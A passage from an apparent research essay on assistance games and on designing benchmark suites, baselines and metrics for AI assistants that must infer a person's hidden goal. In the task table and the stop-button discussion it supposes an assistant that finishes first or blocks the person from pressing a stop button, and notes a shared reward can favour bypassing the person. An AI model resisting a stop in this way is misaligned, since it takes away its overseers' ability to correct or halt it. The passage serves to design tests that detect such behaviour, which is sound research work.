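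The best answer is to give up the single number and keep the uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes in this direction and treats the off-switch problem as a special case of an assistance game. An assistant can score each option separately on every value the person holds, and refuse to rank two options when neither is at least as good on all of them. Say it is arranging care for an elderly man who values both safety and independence:

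| Plan | Safety | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visits | 8 | 3 |
| An alarm button | 4 | 7 |
| A weekly phone call | 3 | 2 |

The phone call is worse than either the visits or the button on both counts, so the assistant can drop it without asking. It can't choose between the other two, so it should leave that choice to him.

Spizzirri anticipates this answer and objects that the assistant must eventually act, which means applying hidden weights, picking arbitrarily or asking a human, and that asking about every decision doesn't scale. But the assistant needs to ask only when the remaining options really are incomparable, which may be rare in many tasks. He also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision, which describes MBAG and most of the other tests. His main objection is to a specification that has stopped changing. This applies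 only partly to an assistance game, where the list of possible goals and the model of the human stay fixed but the assistant's belief keeps changing.

The answer does make learning harder. In the standard game, if the man chooses the alarm button, the assistant concludes that he gives more weight to independence and uses this the next time. But if the two plans were incomparable, his choice revealed no such weight, and he could reasonably choose the visits next month. The assistant would have to work out which choices are evidence of a lasting preference and which only settle the matter for now. It can do this with Bayes' rule only if its model of the human already includes that distinction.

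## What a standard suite would need to test

Researchers still have no agreed suite of environments for comparing assistants that can't see the goal, and none of the benchmarks published in 2026 seems to provide one. In his TalkRL interview, Shah said that people working on learning from human feedback tended to make up a new environment for each method. Researchers working on assistance have done the same. Laidlaw and colleagues built MBAG, *ColorGrid* introduced a grid of coloured blocks, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worked through an example with two shapes. Nobody can tell from these separate results which method is better.

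The closest new candidates leave out the hidden goal. *JaxAHT* (2026) provides a standard set of partners for three cooperative games, but all the players know the team's goal. Assistax gives the robot a list of the person's preferences. *EMIP* (Terao, Sagara and colleagues, 2026) presents a Minecraft platform on which several people and AI agents can talk and act at the same time. It would suit an assistance experiment because it records what each agent saw and when, but it doesn't include scored tasks.

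Two older suites each cover one part of the problem. In 2023, Morad and colleagues released POPGym, a collection of small partially observable games that test memory. In one game, the agent has to report how often it has seen a particular card, so it must keep a running total, much as it would to update a belief about a person's goal. A network that can't do this will probably make a poor assistant. But POPGym has no human player, so a good score doesn't show that a network can work out what someone's actions mean.

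DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) tests agents in games ranging from cooperative to competitive, with partners they did not train with. Each player collects its own reward, and the score counts only the rewards of the agents under test. An agent can therefore score well by exploiting its partners, and their goals matter only if they affect the agent's own reward.

### A task for each ability

If one large game requires every ability at once, a low score doesn't show which one is missing. A suite therefore needs small tasks that isolate them. Most of the following are variations on earlier examples:

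| Ability | Task | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Acting usefully before knowing the goal | The person wants one of ten houses, all with the same foundation, and gives no clue until step 30 of 50 | Waiting until it is sure |
| Delaying a choice until an answer comes | One pie crust suits three fillings, and the person names the filling later | Guessing the filling, or not even making the crust |
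| Asking only relevant questions | The assistant can ask ten questions at a small cost each, and only one answer would change what it should do | Asking everything, or nothing |
| Learning from ordinary actions | The person builds a tower or a wall without saying which | Helping everyone in the same way |
| Using corrections | The person breaks one of the assistant's blocks, because the plan has either a lower wall or a battlement | Repeating the mistake, or breaking correct blocks too |
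| Following a changed goal | The person switches from red blocks to blue ones without announcing it | Sticking to the old goal, or dropping it after one slip |
| Handling hidden facts | Only the assistant can see whether an installation failed, and it can show the person the error messages | Interfering with what the person can observe |
| Accepting a stop | The person presses a stop button while the assistant is confident that it is right | Finishing first, or keeping the person away from the button |

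Each task also needs a twin in which the same behaviour would be wrong or useless. In the twin of the pie task, the person never names a filling, so the assistant should guess. An assistant that has only learned to stop after the crust will do well in the original and badly in the twin. In the twin of the question task, no answer would change what the assistant should do. Wu and colleagues' trained model, which asked more about both clear and ambiguous questions, would do better in the original and worse in the twin.

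*Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) uses pairs like this in HiddenCoop, a benchmark of 74 task pairs. The two tasks in each pair have the same goals, objects and starting positions, but in one of them some objects need two agents to handle them. An agent finds this out only by trying, or when the other agent tells it. Comparing results within pairs shows how much worse each method does because of the hidden requirement. HiddenCoop makes its goals public, but the same design would work for hidden goals.

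The foundation task tests for a common weakness in systems that infer a goal and then plan for it. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that such systems help only once they have settled on a goal, which can leave no time to act when there are many possible goals. An assistant that waits for a clue in this task wastes 60 per cent of the episode.

One can calculate how quickly the assistant should react to a changed goal. Suppose the person wants one of three colours and has a 2 per cent chance of switching between one block and the next. They pick the right colour 90 per cent of the time and each wrong colour 5 per cent of the time. If the assistant gives red a probability of 0.97 and the person picks up a blue block, the probability of red should fall only to about 0.77. After a second blue block in a row, the probability of blue should be about 0.83. In the twin, the person picks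 one blue block by mistake and then goes back to red, and the assistant should stay with red throughout.

To test whether an assistant accepts a stop, a suite should measure how often it stops immediately and how much it changes after the person has pressed the button. The shared reward can't measure this. In the earlier flight example, it favours bypassing the person whenever the person is more likely than the robot to be wrong. In the twin, the button is disconnected and the assistant knows it. An assistant that stands in front of the button more often when the button works is probably trying to avoid being stopped.

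### What to compare an assistant with

A score means little without other assistants for comparison. Six are useful, because each can rule out a different explanation of the result:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No assistant | The person would have done just as well alone |
| Known-goal assistant | The task is too hard even for an assistant that knows the goal |
| Short-sighted assistant, with the same belief but no planning for later information | Inferring the goal was enough, and looking ahead added nothing |
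| Goal-blind assistant, which does only jobs that suit every goal | The assistant didn't need to infer the goal |
| Imitation-trained assistant | Copying recorded helpers would have worked as well |
| Expert human, who can't see the goal either | Nobody could do better without knowing the goal |

The short-sighted assistant should use the same goal predictor as the assistant under test, so that the two differ only in how they plan. Laidlaw and colleagues' main comparisons for MBAG include no short-sighted, goal-blind or known-goal assistant.

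A goal-blind comparison can show how much of an agent's benefit comes from predicting what the user needs. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) tests a language-model agent that uses idle time to prepare for what the user may need next. Preparing without predicting those needs took an average of 69,800 tokens per scenario but reduced the user's effort by only 1.1 per cent compared with an agent that made no preparations. When the agent also predicted the user's needs, the reduction was 11.7 per cent. The benefit therefore came mostly from predicting the right needs rather than from doing more work.

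The known-goal assistant needs careful training. In theory it can't do worse than an assistant without the goal, because it could ignore what it knows, but it is also a trained network, and its training may go badly. *JaxAHT* had a similar problem when estimating the best possible score with each partner. It trained a PPO agent for each partner, but agents trained with many partners sometimes scored higher. The paper suggests that experience with varied partners helped those agents learn to work with difficult ones. *JaxAHT* then raised each estimate to the best score that any agent had achieved with that partner.

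### What to measure

A suite should report at least four things:

- task completion, which is how close the final result is to the goal, with unwanted changes counted against it;
- human effort saved, which is how many fewer actions the person needs than they would alone for the same result;
- harm done, which includes damage that somebody later repaired, stops that the assistant ignored and facts that it hid;
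- questions asked, and how many of the answers changed what the assistant did.

Completion and effort are easier to interpret on a scale that starts with no assistant and ends with the known-goal assistant:

normalized score = (assistant − no assistant) / (known-goal assistant − no assistant).

The same formula works for a measure where lower is better, such as the number of actions the person takes, because both differences change sign. An assistant that makes no difference scores 0, one that helps as much as if it knew the goal scores 1, and one that gets in the way scores below 0.

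Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting game has all the numbers needed to calculate the normalized score. When each human move carried a penalty of 0.4, the average reward was 1.2 without an assistant, 3.6 with an assistant that had a memory, and 4.0 with one that was given the goal. The assistant with a memory therefore scores (3.6 − 1.2) / (4.0 − 1.2), or 0.86, while the assistant without a memory scores 0.29. When there was no penalty for moving, the scores were 0.67 with a memory and 0.11 without.

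*JaxAHT* divides the team's reward by the best possible reward with that partner, without first subtracting what the partner would earn alone. This corrects for weak partners, but it would make useless assistants look good. In the version with free movement, the assistant without a memory would score 0.84 (4.1/4.9), while having no assistant would score 0.82.

Subtracting the reward the person earns alone makes the score more sensitive to noise. When moves carry no penalty, the known-goal assistant adds only 0.9 to the reward, so a random error of 0.1 in the tested assistant's reward changes its normalized score by 0.11. When moves carry a large penalty, the same error changes the score by less than 0.04. Averages should exclude tasks on which even the known-goal assistant barely helps. A badly trained known-goal assistant also distorts the score. If the person earns 40 alone and 70 with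 the tested assistant, and would earn 100 with perfect help, the score should be 0.5, but it becomes 0.75 if the known-goal assistant reaches only 80.

Even a perfect assistant may score less than 1, because it has to spend time finding out the goal. In the earlier example with tea and coffee, the best policy is to ask first, which earns 8.5, while an assistant that already knew the answer would earn 10. If nobody else makes a drink, the highest possible score is therefore 0.85. A suite should publish this exact limit for small games. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure assistance regret against the best pair of human and assistant policies, but nobody can compute that pair for a game like MBAG.

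### How an assistant can save effort and still be unhelpful

Suppose a person has a plan for a house of 100 blocks and would place all of them alone. They try two assistants and finish the house with both:

| | Careful assistant | Eager assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct blocks it places | 40 | 55 |
| Unwanted blocks it places | 2 | 25 |
| Unwanted blocks the person removes | 2 | 5 |
| Person's actions | 62 | 50 |
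| Unwanted blocks left at the end | 0 | 20 |

Suppose an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced the person's actions to 40. The careful assistant then has a normalized effort score of 0.63 and the eager one 0.83. The eager assistant scores higher only because the person gave up clearing away a shed they never wanted. Removing the whole shed would have brought their total to 70 actions, more than with the careful assistant. A completion measure that checks only whether the planned blocks are in place would give both assistants full marks. MBAG's edit distance would count the 20 shed blocks that are left.

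A test that scores only the final result will miss some unwanted help. If someone was looking forward to choosing the decorations, an assistant that guesses them all correctly gets a perfect score even though it took away something the person wanted to do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that people care about this. Its test environment, Proactivity-Gym, simulates a user over seven to ten days. The agent can prepare something in the background, suggest it, or carry it out without asking, and users differ in how far they want it to go.

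Across 23 combinations of language models and supporting software, skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with good timing (r = 0.31) and with going as far as the user wanted (r = 0.34). In a separate study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent misjudged when to act or how far to go just once, even when the outcome was correct. Trust didn't always recover when the agent went back to behaving as they wanted. When language models rated the agents' trustworthiness, their ratings changed fairly little in response to such misjudgements and followed task skill more closely. A suite that used a language model to judge this kind of harm would therefore need to check its judgements against people's. *HALO* (2026) instead collects human verdicts on whether an agent should have stepped in, when, and how far.

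A high completion score can also hide how much the user had to explain. In *π-Bench* (2026), the simulated user eventually states every requirement the agent has not discovered. An agent that waits for this can still complete the task, so the benchmark scores task completion and the discovery of requirements separately. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), a suite for Minecraft agents, scores tasks as pass or fail, and its designers plan to add the number of clarifying questions and the rate of repairs.

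Some benchmarks combine two kinds of mistake in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* scores questions this way, with precision as the share of questions that are useful and recall as the share of missing facts that the questions uncover. *ProAgentBench* (2026) uses an F1 score to balance unnecessary interruptions against missed chances to help.

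Suppose a task has five missing facts. One assistant asks ten questions, four of which uncover one fact each, for a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.53. Another asks two questions and uncovers a fact with each, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an F1 score of 0.57. The F1 scores are almost equal, but the first assistant has one fact left to guess and the second has three. The first is clearly better if a wrong guess would waste a day's work, while the second is better if mistakes are easy to fix and the user is busy.

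### Letting people judge

BASALT, a Minecraft competition that started in 2021, gives entrants a description of each task but no reward function. Shah, one of its designers, gives the example of making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Entrants can use demonstrations, human feedback, handwritten rules or a reward function of their own, but they can't extract extra information about the game's state from the simulator. People compare two agents at a time and decide which did better, and a rating system called TrueSkill turns their decisions into scores.

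Shah argues that the judging has to involve people, because anyone could turn an automatic test into a reward function. Using human judges also removes an advantage that researchers often have without noticing. If a game has a true reward, they can use it to choose the settings for an algorithm that is supposed to work without that reward. MBAG has this problem too, since the experimenters can see how well each version of an assistant scores and adjust the assistant accordingly.

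The two best entries in 2021 were very different. In the *TalkRL* interview, the host said the winning team divided the problem into parts and used more than 80,000 labelled images. Shah added that the team combined a lot of engineering with a navigation policy trained by behaviour cloning. The runner-up came close behind with a new, more general learning method. Shah considers it a benefit that the competition shows how much domain knowledge helps in practice. But allowing domain knowledge makes it harder to compare learning algorithms, because a good result may come from the engineering around the algorithm. A suite could have an open track like BASALT's and another in which everyone uses the same inputs and training data.

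Training for BASALT can take little compute. Shah estimated that the behaviour-cloning baseline took a couple of hours on one graphics processor, and that an imitation method that also practises in the game would take a day or two. Judging is harder to scale because every new agent needs more human comparisons. For example, comparing each pair of 20 agents ten times on each of four tasks would take 7,600 judgements, or over 600 hours at five minutes each. A rating system reduces this because it doesn't need every pair. Exact scores will differ with new judges, though Shah expects them to be similar.

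BASALT doesn't test assistance, because its agents work alone and their designers know the task before training starts, so the agents don't have to discover it from a person during play. But its use of human judges would suit the parts of assistance that a formula misses. The person who received help is often the best judge of whether it was unwanted, and other people could watch short clips and judge whether the assistant got in the way.

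### New goals and new people

A suite has to test assistants with goals and people that weren't in their training, and it should vary the two separately. If an assistant does well with new houses and familiar human models but badly with new human models, it has probably learned the habits of its training partners. If it does badly only with new houses, it has probably memorized the old ones. Testing both changes together shows how well it copes with the combination, but a low score wouldn't reveal the cause. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) has separate tracks for unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar kitchens in Overcooked.

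The held-out human models should come from different people, not just from another algorithm applied to the same recordings. *JaxAHT* combines handwritten partners, partners trained by reinforcement learning and partners based on human play. For one of its environments, its designers collected 1,299 games by 180 people. They also keep a separate group of partners for choosing each algorithm's settings, because they try up to 140 combinations per algorithm. If all 140 were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 2 points, the one with the highest score would appear about 5 points better than it really was. Retesting it with partners not used to choose it removes this bias.

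New partners make a useful test only if they require different behaviour. *JaxAHT* checks this by training an agent for each partner and then testing it with all the others. If most agents do well with everyone, the partners are too similar. Goals could be checked in the same way, by giving a known-goal assistant the wrong house as its goal, for each house the person might want. If the person finishes just as quickly as when the assistant has the right goal, the assistant doesn't need to tell those houses apart, however many there are.

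A suite also has to specify in advance which partners are for training and which are for testing. The gap Hinckeldey and colleagues found between training and testing partners depended heavily on this split, so if it isn't fixed, researchers could make the same assistant look better or worse by changing it.

The final test should involve real people, mainly to check whether the simulated humans ranked the assistants correctly. It can be small if the differences between assistants are large. If 16 people each use two assistants, and 70 per cent of the population would prefer the better one, a majority of the 16 will choose it about 93 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent would prefer it, that falls to about 72 per cent. A test of this size should therefore compare assistants that are far apart in the simulated ranking, including one that does well only with its own training partner. If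 people rank those in a different order, there is little reason to trust the simulated ranking of assistants that are close together.

### How much training to allow

*JaxAHT* also shows why comparisons need equal training budgets. On most of its games, methods that learn to work with a given set of partners get 30 million steps, and methods that also create the partners get 195 million. With these limits and equal tuning, some older methods did surprisingly well against newer ones meant to improve on them. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less strictly.

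No method was best at everything. Adding an explicit model of the partner to PPO helped in Overcooked, where players take on different roles, made little difference in a food-collecting game, and hurt in a small version of the card game Hanabi. If a suite had included only one of these games, the conclusion about whether such models help would have depended on which one. Whether AssistanceZero's goal head helps could also depend on the game, but nobody has compared it with PPO outside MBAG.

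A suite for assistance should limit total computation as well as the number of game steps, because methods like AssistanceZero use computation for search. It should also count the recordings of people each method uses, because an assistant trained with a better human model has an advantage unrelated to its algorithm.

The number of training runs matters too. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3.2 points with five random seeds each, and 1.8 with 16. *JaxAHT*'s comparison uses five seeds and Assistax uses 16. Five seeds would be too few to confirm the PPO assistants' small gains in MBAG.

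Fast simulators make these repetitions practical. *JaxAHT* reports that training one agent in the food-collecting game took about 8 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for an older implementation. Training 300 at once took 126 minutes on a single graphics processor. It estimates that training them one after another with the older implementation would take 202 hours.

If eight assistance tasks ran as fast as Assistax, at about 20 minutes per run, training one algorithm with ten seeds on each would take about 27 hours on one processor. Trying 140 combinations of settings on each task would take another 373 hours, or more than two weeks, unless several runs could share the processor. Most of the computation would therefore go to choosing the settings, and a suite that limits only the final training run would leave it uncontrolled.
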